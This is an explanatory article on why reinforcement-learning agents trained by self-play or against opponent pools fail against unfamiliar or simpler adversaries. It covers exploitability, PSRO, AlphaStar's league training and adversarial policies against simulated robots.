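# Brittleness of Learned Autonomous Control Against Unfamiliar or Simpler Adversaries

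## How agents learn against opponents, and what brittleness means

In autonomous control, a machine chooses its own actions, such as how to steer an aircraft or which computer to cut off from a network. Engineers can write the machine's rules by hand. They can also let it practise, usually in simulation, against opponents that try to defeat it, and keep the behaviour that works. Practice has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. Yet Go programs trained this way, though far stronger than any human, have lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when opponents or conditions differ from those in training.

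### Practice against a pool of opponents

Agents usually learn to face opponents through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns each observation into an action. The training program repeatedly adjusts the network to make actions that led to reward more likely.

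*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent of this kind, which Lockheed Martin built for a simulated dogfighting contest set up by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agent observed the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, and set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle of its F-16 fifty times per simulated second. It received reward for damaging the other aircraft. An untrained agent almost never gets into firing position, so the engineers added smaller rewards for steps along the way, such as getting behind the opponent.

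The reward an action earns depends on the opponent. The opponent pool is the set of opponents an agent meets in training and how often it meets each one. Lockheed's agent started against easy, scripted opponents, and in all it met thirty different opponents as well as copies of itself. Over time, the training program picked harder opponents more often, but it kept each opponent's chance of being picked next between 0.2% and 11.7%.

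In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. This supplies endless opponents of roughly the right strength, and nobody has to design them. But MacQueen and Wright (2023) point out in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that the opponents an agent faces after training may behave quite differently from those copies.

All of this fits in one formula. Write $u(\pi, o)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns against opponent $o$, and $\mu(o)$ for the share of practice spent against that opponent. Training looks for the policy that maximises

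$$J(\pi) = \sum_{o} \mu(o)\, u(\pi, o).$$

An opponent outside the pool has $\mu(o) = 0$, so it contributes nothing to the objective. Two policies that score the same inside the pool therefore have the same objective value, even if one beats every outside opponent and the other loses to all of them. An agent may still handle outside opponents well, because it uses one network in every situation and some skills carry over, but this is a by-product that training does not measure.

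Being in the pool helps only in proportion to frequency. At a frequency of 0.2%, turning certain defeat into certain victory raises the agent's average win rate by 0.2 percentage points. Losing two points against a single opponent at 11.7% would wipe that out. (Lockheed's scheme partly corrects for this, since opponents that keep winning come up more often.)

Designers average an agent's reward over a pool of opponents because expected reward is defined only once someone has chosen an opponent or a distribution of opponents (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*). The right distribution may be impractical to find or may not exist, so the designer has to supply one. The pool is in effect a forecast of which opponents the agent will meet.

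### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent or mixture of opponents. Training against a fixed pool is a search for the best response to that pool.

A best response to one opponent can do very badly against others. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) modelled seven two-player Texas hold'em programs from their observed play and computed an approximate best response to each model. When they played every response against every program, each did well against its own target and mostly lost to the rest. One of the programs, A60, was a failed experiment and a terrible player. The response built for A60 won 2,170 millibets a hand from it (a millibet is a thousandth of a small bet), while a player who folds every hand loses only 750. Yet all six responses built for the other programs lost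 to A60, by between 48 and 557 millibets a hand. They had specialised in exploiting weaknesses that A60 did not have, and were vulnerable to the way it played instead.

An eighth program in the same tournament beat A60 and lost to none of the seven. It approximated a Nash equilibrium and was not fitted to any opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

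In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium strategies carry a guarantee. Each such game has a value $v$, the best average score that a player can secure against the worst possible opponent:

$$v = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{o}\, u(\pi, o).$$

An equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ attains it, so $u(\pi^*, o) \ge v$ for every opponent $o$. The minimum runs over all opponents, including clumsy, random and scripted ones. If some crude opponent could push the policy's average below $v$, the minimum would lie below $v$ and the policy would not be an equilibrium policy in the first place. Exploitability measures the distance from this ideal. It is how far a policy's worst-case score falls below the score that the best possible strategy can guarantee:

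$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{o}\, u(\pi, o).$$

(Some authors average this figure over the two sides of the game.)

If an agent's average score against any opponent, even a simple one, is below the value of the game, its training did not reach equilibrium. This inference requires enough games to measure the average reliably. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a poker player who is better by 10 millibets a hand needs over a million hands to be 95% sure of being ahead. The value of the game also need not be an even score. Rudolph and colleagues analysed a small version of the board game Hex with hidden moves, in which the first player can always force a win, so the second player can play perfectly and still lose every game.

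The guarantee is also only a floor. The near-equilibrium poker program beat A60 by 93 millibets a hand, where the tailored response made 2,170.

### An invented example with two threats

In this invented example, a pilot agent can perform two evasive manoeuvres and may face two kinds of missile. Manoeuvre A works by deceiving a sensor that only the advanced missile carries. The numbers, also invented, are chances of survival.

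| Policy | Advanced threat | Simple threat | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80% | 40% | 40% | 25 points |
| Always B | 50% | 90% | 50% | 15 points |
| A or B at even odds | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 |

An agent that practises only against advanced threats learns A, because A succeeds against them 80% of the time and B 50%. If simple threats make up a share $q$ of its practice, A's average success rate is $80 - 40q$ percent and B's is $50 + 40q$ percent, so B does better only when $q$ exceeds 0.375. An agent that meets the simple threat in a third of its practice flights therefore still learns A, which fails against that threat 60% of the time. The training program is working correctly, because A has the higher average success rate against that mix of opponents.

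If the enemy can choose the missile, it can pick the one that more often defeats whichever manoeuvre the agent always uses. If the agent instead chooses between A and B at random with equal probability, it survives the advanced threat with probability $(80 + 50)/2 = 65\%$ and the simple one with probability $(40 + 90)/2 = 65\%$, so the enemy's choice makes no difference. No other policy guarantees a higher survival rate, so 65% is the value of the game. Always choosing A guarantees only 40%, which is 25 points lower.

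Setting the pool to exactly 37.5% simple threats, the enemy's own equilibrium mixture, does not reliably produce the coin toss. At that mixture A, B and every blend of them score 65%, so the objective favors none of them and training may stop at A. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, always playing Rock does as well as any other strategy, but it loses once the opponent switches to always playing Paper.

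This training lacks an opponent that reacts. Fictitious play, a procedure from the 1950s, repeatedly computes a best response to the average of all earlier strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, that average approaches equilibrium. League training has the same goal but uses neural networks. It trains against a growing pool of agents, including some built to find the main agent's weaknesses.

The coin toss lowers survival against the advanced threat by 15 points. A designer who knew that only advanced missiles would come should train on those and take A. The choice between the two approaches depends on how far the designer trusts the forecast, and intermediate approaches are possible. Johanson and colleagues computed responses to an opponent that follows the forecast with some fixed probability and otherwise does whatever hurts the responder most. The pure best response to A60 won 2,170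 millibets a hand from it but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other programs. The compromise response won only 582 from A60 but lost at most 45 to any other program. The compromise looks better unless the forecast is nearly certain.

In the same table, two agents are equally brittle but differ in exploitability. The agent that trained on advanced threats and learned A drops 40 points when the simple threat appears, and the agent that trained on simple threats and learned B drops 40 points when the advanced threat appears. Their exploitabilities are 25 and 15. MacQueen and Wright measure the drop separately as vulnerability, which is the score in training minus the worst score against a stated set of new opponents. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the extreme case, in which a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly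 as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since both are certain to lose in the worst case. Only the strong program is brittle, because the other program's score was already as low as it could be.

### Finding the worst case

Computing exploitability exactly requires searching the whole game, which is infeasible for Go, with its roughly $10^{170}$ decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore freeze the agent and train a second agent to beat it. Because the first agent no longer changes, training the second is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A successful attacker proves that the agent has a weakness, but an attacker may also fail because it is weak itself, so the method gives only a lower bound on exploitability. They also suggest measuring how much training the attacker needed, which does distinguish the chess program from the one that resigns.

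Match results can hide how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard method in a small poker game, and it lost to a near-equilibrium program by 0.72 chips a game. A best response, the strategy that wins the most against a given player, could win about 2.4 chips a game from the agent, slightly more than a best response could win from a player that acts at random.

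According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably finds the equilibrium in zero-sum games where both sides see everything, such as chess and Go. The proof assumes idealised learning, and a network that trains for a finite time can stop well short of the equilibrium. Where players hide information or move simultaneously, self-play can cycle. For example, training against a policy that favours Rock produces one that favours Paper, and training against that produces one that favours Scissors. Rudolph and colleagues nevertheless found that, over 7,000 training runs in five games with exactly computable exploitability, well-tuned general-purpose methods in self-play did at least as well as algorithms designed around equilibrium theory. Their results weaken the argument, accepted by researchers for years, that cycling is a reason to avoid plain self-play in such games.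 Four of the five games resemble one another, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that careless tuning caused some of the failures that people had blamed on self-play.

### Where the guarantee lapses

The guarantee needs exactly two players with opposed interests. MacQueen and Wright show how it can fail with a third. In their game, player 0 may relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 may each attack player 0 or attack each other. Defending always gives player 0 a score of zero. It is an equilibrium for player 0 to relax while the other two fight, because no player gains by changing strategy alone. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 while it relaxes, it suffers a loss that defending would have prevented. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) reports a related failure in practice. In two simple symmetric games, none of the self-play methods tested reliably secured an equal share of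 the winnings, even against opponents that never adapted.

An agent can play well without a theoretical guarantee. Pluribus, the program that Brown and Sandholm built through self-play, beat elite professionals at six-player poker, although no theorem guaranteed its performance in that game.

Payoffs that are not zero-sum cause a different problem. Suppose two agents each choose *a* or *b* and score a point only if they match. One agent practises with copies of itself and settles on *a*, while another does the same and settles on *b*. Both play perfectly with their own copies but score nothing when paired with each other. Any task that involves human or machine teammates has this problem to some degree.

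Finally, the theorem applies only to the simulated game. If the real missile turns faster than the simulated one, the agent has solved a different game from the one it faces.

### Three senses of "simpler"

People who report that an agent lost to a simpler adversary can mean several things, and the difference matters for what the loss shows.

The opponent may be less skilled, meaning that it makes worse choices and loses to competent players. A60 is one such opponent. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, studied another in a game whose perfect strategy is known. An attacker splits its pieces into two groups, the defender destroys one group, and the pieces in the other climb a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches the top. The best attacker splits the pieces as evenly as it can. A worse attacker splits them unevenly,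 which ought to make it obvious which group to destroy. Yet defenders trained only against the best attacker did markedly worse against the worse one. The researchers found that the defenders sometimes destroyed an empty group and let the pieces in the other group climb. A perfect defender always wins from the starting positions in these tests, so every defeat means that the defender departed from equilibrium play.

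A likely explanation is that poor play leads to situations that never arise in good play. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) warn in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent trained only against equilibrium opponents may not cope in parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches.

An opponent may also behave more simply, following a short script instead of a flexible policy. Its simplicity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that always plays Paper beats an agent that always plays Rock every time. The AlphaDogfight organisers also supplied scripted opponents, including one kind that flew rather like a cruise missile.

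The opponent may also have cruder equipment, such as a slower missile, an older radar or a cheaper drone. The equilibrium guarantee covers every choice the opponent has in the modelled game, but nothing outside it. If the simulator contains only advanced missiles, the guarantee does not cover an opponent that fires a crude one, even when the policy has zero exploitability.

### Three sources of failure

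An agent can lose to an opponent it never met in training, as Raghu and colleagues' defenders did. The natural remedy is to train against a wider pool of opponents, which need not include the one that beats the agent. Defenders trained against an attacker that was itself learning did noticeably better against the uneven splitter, although they had never met it either.

An agent can also lose to an opponent it met too rarely in training. In the invented example, this happens when simple threats make up some of the practice pool but less than 37.5%. Training longer doesn't help, because the agent has already found the best policy for that pool. The designer has to change how often each opponent appears, or replace the average with a worst-case objective.

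The simulator may also be wrong, so that the agent practises against the right opponent in the right proportion but learns from false scores. Suppose the only change to the invented example is that the simulator gives manoeuvre A 80% survival against the simple threat, when the true figure is 40%. An even split of practice now selects A. A worst-case calculation does too, because A has 80% survival against every threat in the simulator. A's exploitability is therefore zero in the simulator, but it is still 25 points in the real world.

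Pope and colleagues found that identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. At fifty decisions a second, these small errors accumulated until some wins became losses. The researchers addressed this by training on rounded numbers. A more general remedy is to randomise the simulator in the hope that reality falls within the range it covers. According to Aerospace America, the US Air Force's Have Remy project did this in 2025 with agents that steer a jet away from missiles.

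Replaying a defeat in the simulator helps identify its cause. If the agent loses there too, the likely cause is the pool of training opponents, and the training log will show whether that opponent was missing or just rare. If the agent wins in the simulator, adding opponents to the pool will not help until someone corrects the simulator.

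## Research games that exposed overfitting to an opponent

An agent overfits to an opponent when it learns habits that work against that opponent but fail against others. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers showed this overfitting in a game with a known perfect strategy, found a way to measure it in games without one, and then tried to prevent it in StarCraft II, one of the most complex games played professionally.

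### A game with a known perfect defence

In most games it is hard to say which move caused a defeat. In the attacker-defender game of Raghu and colleagues, a short formula gives the right choice in every position, so a defender's mistakes are easy to identify.

The game has levels from 0 to $K$, and the attacker's pieces start on the lower ones. Each turn, the defender destroys one of the attacker's two groups of pieces, and the other group climbs a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches level $K$ before the defender has destroyed them all.

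The formula gives each piece a weight that doubles with every level. A piece at level $K$ counts 1, a piece one level below counts 1/2, the next level down 1/4, and so on. The potential of a position $S$ with $n_i$ pieces at level $i$ is the total:

$$\phi(S) = \sum_{i} n_i\, 2^{-(K-i)}.$$

If the defender tosses a coin every turn, a piece must survive $K-i$ tosses to reach the top, so its weight equals its chance of getting there. The potential is therefore the average number of pieces that reach the top against this defender.

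If the potential starts below 1, the defender can always win by destroying whichever group has the higher potential. Suppose the groups have potentials $a \ge b$, with $a + b < 1$. After the defender destroys the first group, the survivors climb a level, which doubles their weights, so the new potential is $2b \le a + b < 1$. A single piece at the top would contribute 1 by itself, so no piece ever gets there. Every surviving piece climbs each turn, so the game ends within $K$ turns, with all the pieces destroyed.

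If the potential starts at 1 or more, the attacker can always win by splitting the pieces into two groups that each have a potential of at least 1/2. The surviving group's potential then doubles to at least 1. With three levels to climb, seven pieces at the bottom have a potential of 7/8, so the attacker loses to a perfect defender. Eight pieces have a potential of exactly 1, and the attacker can split them four and four, then two and two, then one and one, until the last piece reaches the top.

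The perfect defence only compares two weighted sums. Raghu and colleagues gave their defenders a neural network with two hidden layers of 300 units, far more than this rule needs. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain why defenders trained on the optimal attacker did so much worse against the one that splits its pieces unevenly. The researchers call this second attacker "disjoint support" because it puts all the pieces from any one level into the same group. The paper plots the drop without stating win rates, but the curve for the unfamiliar attacker levels off well below the curve for the familiar one.

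The rules suggest why training against the optimal attacker is a poor way to learn which group to destroy. Suppose the potential is 0.8 and the attacker splits it into 0.4 and 0.4. Whichever group the defender destroys, the survivors double to 0.8, so the defender learns nothing from the choice. If the split is 0.6 and 0.2, destroying the larger group leaves 0.4, while destroying the smaller one leaves 1.2, from which a good attacker can force a win. Pieces do not always divide evenly, so a defender that trains against the optimal attacker does see some unequal groups, but it sees few of the very unequal ones where a mistake does the most harm.

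The network's confidence did not reliably show when it was wrong. Confidence rose with the difference in potential between the groups, even on moves that the network got wrong. Its crudest mistake, destroying an empty group while pieces in the other group climbed, became more common as the researchers added levels.

In other experiments, Raghu and colleagues report that defenders learned a much more general policy when the attacker usually played optimally but occasionally switched to the disjoint-support strategy. This is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar opponents, since the defenders had now trained against both strategies. The defenders that improved by training against a learning attacker are better evidence, since they had never met the disjoint-support one. The learning attackers were often poor players. With fifteen levels and a starting potential of 1.1, which a perfect attacker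 always wins, the attacker lost to the defender that was learning alongside it. An attacker trained alone against the perfect defender did win from there. It seems that an imperfect, changing attacker produced a wider range of positions, and that this helped the defender more than facing perfect play.

In the same game, move accuracy can be a misleading measure of a player's strength. Raghu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the perfect move on positions a reinforcement-learning defender had faced. This network chose the perfect move more often than the defender did but won less often. The defender was more accurate in the last couple of moves and through most of the early game, and the researchers conjecture that it had learned to focus on the moves that decide games.

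### Cross-play between separate training runs

Few games come with a formula for perfect play. Lanctot and colleagues, at DeepMind, devised a test of overfitting that needs only repeated training.

Their main example is laser tag on a small grid. Two agents move around a map, each seeing only the area near it, and fire beams of light. An agent that hits the other twice scores a point and sends its opponent back to a starting position. Both agents learn at the same time, and each treats the other as part of the environment. The researchers call this independent reinforcement learning.

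The researchers ran the same training several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's chance events. They then paired the first player from every run with the second player from every run and recorded each pair's combined score, averaged over 100 episodes. In the resulting cross-play matrix, the diagonal holds the scores of agents that trained together, and the other entries hold the scores of agents from different runs. All the agents had the same algorithm, map and amount of practice, so the unfamiliar partners were no weaker or cruder than the familiar ones and differed only in the behavior they had learned.

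With $\bar{D}$ for the average on the diagonal and $\bar{O}$ for the average off it, the proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

Two policies that learn together come to depend on each other, an effect Lanctot and colleagues named joint policy correlation. On the smallest map, agents that had trained together scored 30.44, compared with 20.03 for agents that had not, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, where agents could see less of the game, the loss was 71.7%.

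The loss shows how much of a good training score depends on a familiar counterpart, but it does not show who would win. Being tagged does not reduce a player's score, and the matrix adds both players' scores together, so a low entry means that the pair made fewer tags between them. One player may have dominated the other, or both may have failed to find each other.

The loss was close to zero in two other tasks, at 0.3% when the agents collected apples and 2.2% when each had to reach a destination. The researchers presume that these tasks need little coordination, so an agent can do well whatever the other one does.

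### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues also proposed a remedy, an algorithm named policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It builds the opponent pool as training proceeds:

1. Start with one policy for each player, which acts at random.
2. Play every combination of the players' policies in simulation and record the average scores in a table.
3. From the table, compute a meta-strategy for each player, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among its existing policies.
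4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the others' meta-strategies. The opponents are frozen, so the new policy approximates a best response to that mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the pool and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with only Rock first adds Paper, the best response to Rock. The equilibrium between Rock and Paper is to play Paper every time, so the pool next adds Scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each with probability one third, and no strategy can beat that on average.

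The rule in step 3 determines the training method. If all the weight goes on the newest policy, each agent learns to beat only its opponent's latest strategy. Equal weights on all earlier policies give fictitious play. Equilibrium weights give an older method, the double oracle algorithm, which is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a finite two-player game if every response is exact. It may have to include every strategy in the game first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The guarantee does not apply to neural networks because their responses are never exact.

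Equilibrium weights can give a policy zero probability, so a new agent gets no practice against it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore reserved a minimum probability for every policy in the pool, including the bad ones.

The full algorithm takes a lot of computation because each response needs a long training run and the table has $K^n$ entries for $n$ players with $K$ policies each. The laser tag experiments used an approximate version that needs less computation and trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. Agents at level 0 act at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of the levels below it. The results below are for ten levels.

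| Map | Training | Trained together | Strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Independent | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Smallest | Ten levels | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Largest | Independent | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Largest | Ten levels | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

The wider pool lowered scores between familiar agents by about 7% on both maps, but it raised scores between unfamiliar agents by a third on the smallest map and nearly tripled them on the largest. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, three levels cut the loss to 24.6% and five cut it to 15.6%, while going from five to ten reduced it by less than one more percentage point.

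Lanctot and colleagues compared their methods with a neural-network version of fictitious play in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. Fictitious play was less exploitable, but PSRO and its parallel version won more from a set of fixed opponents, one of which played at random. The researchers suggest that their agents had trained specifically to find flaws in other policies and could adjust when they recognised one during a game. Johanson and colleagues had found the same trade-off in Texas hold'em.

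### AlphaStar and the problem of cycles

In laser tag, a pool of ten levels was enough to remove most of the loss. StarCraft II has a far larger range of strategies. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's base, and sees enemy units only when its own units are nearby. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that chooses among roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step.

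StarCraft is non-transitive, meaning that even if strategy A beats B and B beats C, C may well beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its current self can therefore cycle through the same strategies without improving overall.

When training goes in circles, agents forget how to beat their earlier versions. Vinyals and colleagues measured this by finding each version's lowest win rate against any of its predecessors and averaging these rates over training. They also rated the agents against a separate set of test opponents, using the Elo scale from chess. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in player is rated 418.

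| Opponents in training | Test rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent that, on this average, lost to one of its predecessors more often than it won. Practising equally against all past versions prevented most of the forgetting but slowed progress, because the agent played many games against opponents it already beat almost every time. Combining self-play with games against the hardest past versions gave the best result on both measures.

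The method for choosing those past versions is prioritised fictitious self-play. When agent $A$ needs an opponent from a set of candidates $\mathcal{C}$, the program picks candidate $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f\big(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B]\big)}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f\big(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C]\big)}.$$

The usual weighting is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against an opponent and a larger $p$ concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. If the agent beats three candidates 90%, 50% and 10% of the time and $p = 2$, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. They receive about 1%, 23% and 76% of the games, instead of the third each would get under equal sampling.

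Under this rule, agents often face a counter-strategy for as long as it keeps beating them, even if it is one among hundreds of past versions. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to training for the worst case. However, agents learn little from opponents that are too hard, so struggling agents use $f(x) = x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents of about their own level.

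### Main agents and exploiters

Prioritised sampling can only draw from strategies already in the pool. To find new ones, Vinyals and colleagues set up a league with three roles.

Main agents are the ones the designers want to keep. They play 35% of their games in self-play, 50% against prioritised past players of every kind, and 15% against past main agents they can no longer beat and past exploiters built to defeat them.

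Main exploiters train only to beat the current main agents. Once an exploiter wins more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or runs out of time, the program saves a frozen copy of it in the league and resets the exploiter to its starting point so it can look for another weakness.

League exploiters train against every past player and look for strategies that beat the whole league. The program also saves frozen copies of these exploiters, and each time it does, it has a 25% chance of resetting the exploiter.

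For each of StarCraft's three playable races, the full league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, or twelve learning agents in total. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players.

In a preprint of the same paper, Vinyals and colleagues counted three-way cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Around 3,000,000 cycles involved at least one exploiter, while around 200 involved only main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The exploiters supplied narrow strategies that beat some players and lost to others, and the main agents learned to cope with these strategies.

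To measure what exploiters contributed, the researchers trained smaller leagues on one map with one race. With main agents only, the main agent's test rating was 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The researchers also played whole leagues against each other, each using its least exploitable mixture of players. The league's score in these matches rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters, and to 62% once league exploiters were added. Some of the test opponents used for the ratings were league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had trained against exploiters had the advantage of having practised against similar opponents.

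Human games mattered even more. Every AlphaStar agent began by imitating human players from 971,000 recorded games. Later training penalized it for straying far from human play and, in some games, rewarded it for following an opening that a person had used. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, well below the very easy built-in player. An agent that started from imitation, without the penalty or opening rewards, reached 1,020. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the opening rewards raised it to 1,540. Much of the variety in AlphaStar's pool thus came from people, and most military or industrial tasks have no comparable archive of expert opponents.

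To test AlphaStar against unfamiliar opponents, Vinyals and colleagues kept out of its training 17 players that followed hand-picked strategies, such as an early rush with cannons. The main agents beat a growing share of these players as training went on. The final agents then played anonymously against people on the game's public servers, thirty games with each race, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This is strong evidence of robustness, because the agents had never met those people. But the opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar and had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that the trial did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play.

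### The game that MaNa won

An earlier AlphaStar had already lost to a person who studied it during a game. In December 2018, a preliminary version played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. It could read the positions of visible units across the whole map at once, while a human player has to move a camera to see them. Each game also used a different agent. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's announcement of the matches, explains that the agents were drawn without replacement from the league's equilibrium mixture, so a weakness that a professional found in one game might not be present in the next.

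DeepMind then trained a prototype that had to use the in-game camera, and MaNa played it in an exhibition match. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, the agent massed a single unit type, the Stalker. MaNa scouted carefully, built an army of Immortals and overpowered the agent.

A single game is weak evidence, and the prototype differed from its predecessors in having a new interface and only seven days of training. But DeepMind had used an internal leaderboard to estimate its rating at over 7,000, above the level of both professionals. A rating earned inside a league measures success against the strategies in that league, so it can overstate an agent's strength against a person who notices what the agent is doing and prepares a specific answer.

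### Population training in 2025 and 2026

League training has since become standard material. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* presents it as one of several population-based methods, which keep a pool of earlier policies and draw opponents from it. Heron Systems used a league of 102 agents for simulated dogfights. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) applies PSRO to small drones that chase and evade one another. The pool starts with a learned policy and several hand-written controllers, some of which only follow set trajectories. Hard opponents are sampled more often, but part of the practice samples all opponents equally, so the drone keeps facing the simple controllers even after it can beat them.

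Recent experiments still find that agents specialise when they train against only one opponent. *MAGE* (2026) trained language-model agents to play noughts and crosses. Some of their opponents were search programs, which choose moves by simulating how the game might continue. An agent trained against one fixed opponent did slightly better than one trained against several when they played a weaker version of such a program. The agent trained against several opponents was sooner to reach a 100% success rate against a stronger version that neither had trained on. Because the unfamiliar opponent was the more skilled one, this comparison provides little evidence of how either agent would handle a cruder one.

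Simple opponents were useful in the training pool, but too many of them did harm. In *MAGE*, an agent that split its practice equally between search programs and simple opponents, which followed fixed patterns or moved at random, succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% for an agent that practised more against the simple patterns.

*DiffFP* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that population methods need extra computation and careful tuning of the adversaries, and that their returns diminish as the population grows. Lanctot and colleagues had already seen returns flatten between five and ten levels. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) continue to develop PSRO.

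A large pool can also contain little variety, so the number of agents in it, whether 102 or 900, is a poor measure of how many different behaviours an agent has met in training. *PopGen* (2026) studied Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must divide the work. The partners generated by self-play, and by a related method that saves partners from several self-play runs, mostly fetched onions. Agents trained with a deliberately varied population scored consistently well, on average, with partners they had not met in training.

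Training with varied partners does not always help. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) trained an agent with a rotating set of teammates that had different network designs and training methods. The agent did not coordinate significantly better with new teammates than one trained by the plain independent method. Both studies concern partners, and an opponent, unlike a partner, has a reason to seek out an agent's weaknesses. Their disagreement fits the pattern that Lanctot and colleagues found in 2017, when agents that played tag lost up to 71.7% of their score with agents they had not trained with, while agents that gathered apples lost almost nothing. If the best action hardly depends on what the other agent does, there is little to overfit to, so more varied training partners make little difference.

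## Simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers beaten by opponents that barely play

AlphaStar's designers trained exploiters alongside the agents they wanted to keep. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) instead trained exploiters against simulated robots that other researchers had already trained and released. In two contests, the exploiters won most of their games while lying on the ground. An adversarial policy, or adversary, is an opponent trained only to beat one fixed agent, called its victim.

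### The contests and the attack

The victims came from a team at OpenAI, which had trained simulated robots to compete in two-player games. Three of the games use humanoid bodies:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The goalkeeper wins unless the ball goes between the posts, provided it stays near the goal.
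- In Sumo Humans, a wrestler wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.

A fourth game, Sumo Ants, has the same rules but four-legged bodies.

Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. OpenAI trained the robots in pairs by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, with each robot playing against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent.

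Gleave and colleagues froze a victim's policy and trained an adversary against it from scratch for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It could play the victim an unlimited number of times, but the attack did not use the victim's network weights. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. The researchers argue that a frozen victim is realistic because engineers normally stop changing a model in a safety-critical system once they have validated it.

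Gleave, Dennis and colleagues' slides for *Adversarial Policies* give win rates against the median victim in each game. The last column, from the paper, covers opponents that move at random or exert no force.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Adversary | Random or motionless |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

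The 86% comes from the best of five training runs. Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same attack eight times in You Shall Not Pass and averaged about 50%, hardly better than the ordinary blocker. Their own stronger attack, which rewards the adversary for changing the victim's actions, averaged about 60%. An independent replication, Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reached 71% in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend. The attack therefore works, but its success varies from run to run. This variation matters little to an attacker, who can discard the failed runs and keep the best one.

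### Winning without playing

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary lies on the ground in a contorted position, never standing up or touching the runner, and the runner falls over. The adversarial goalkeeper also drops to the ground and wriggles without trying to block the ball, and the kicker fails to kick or falls.

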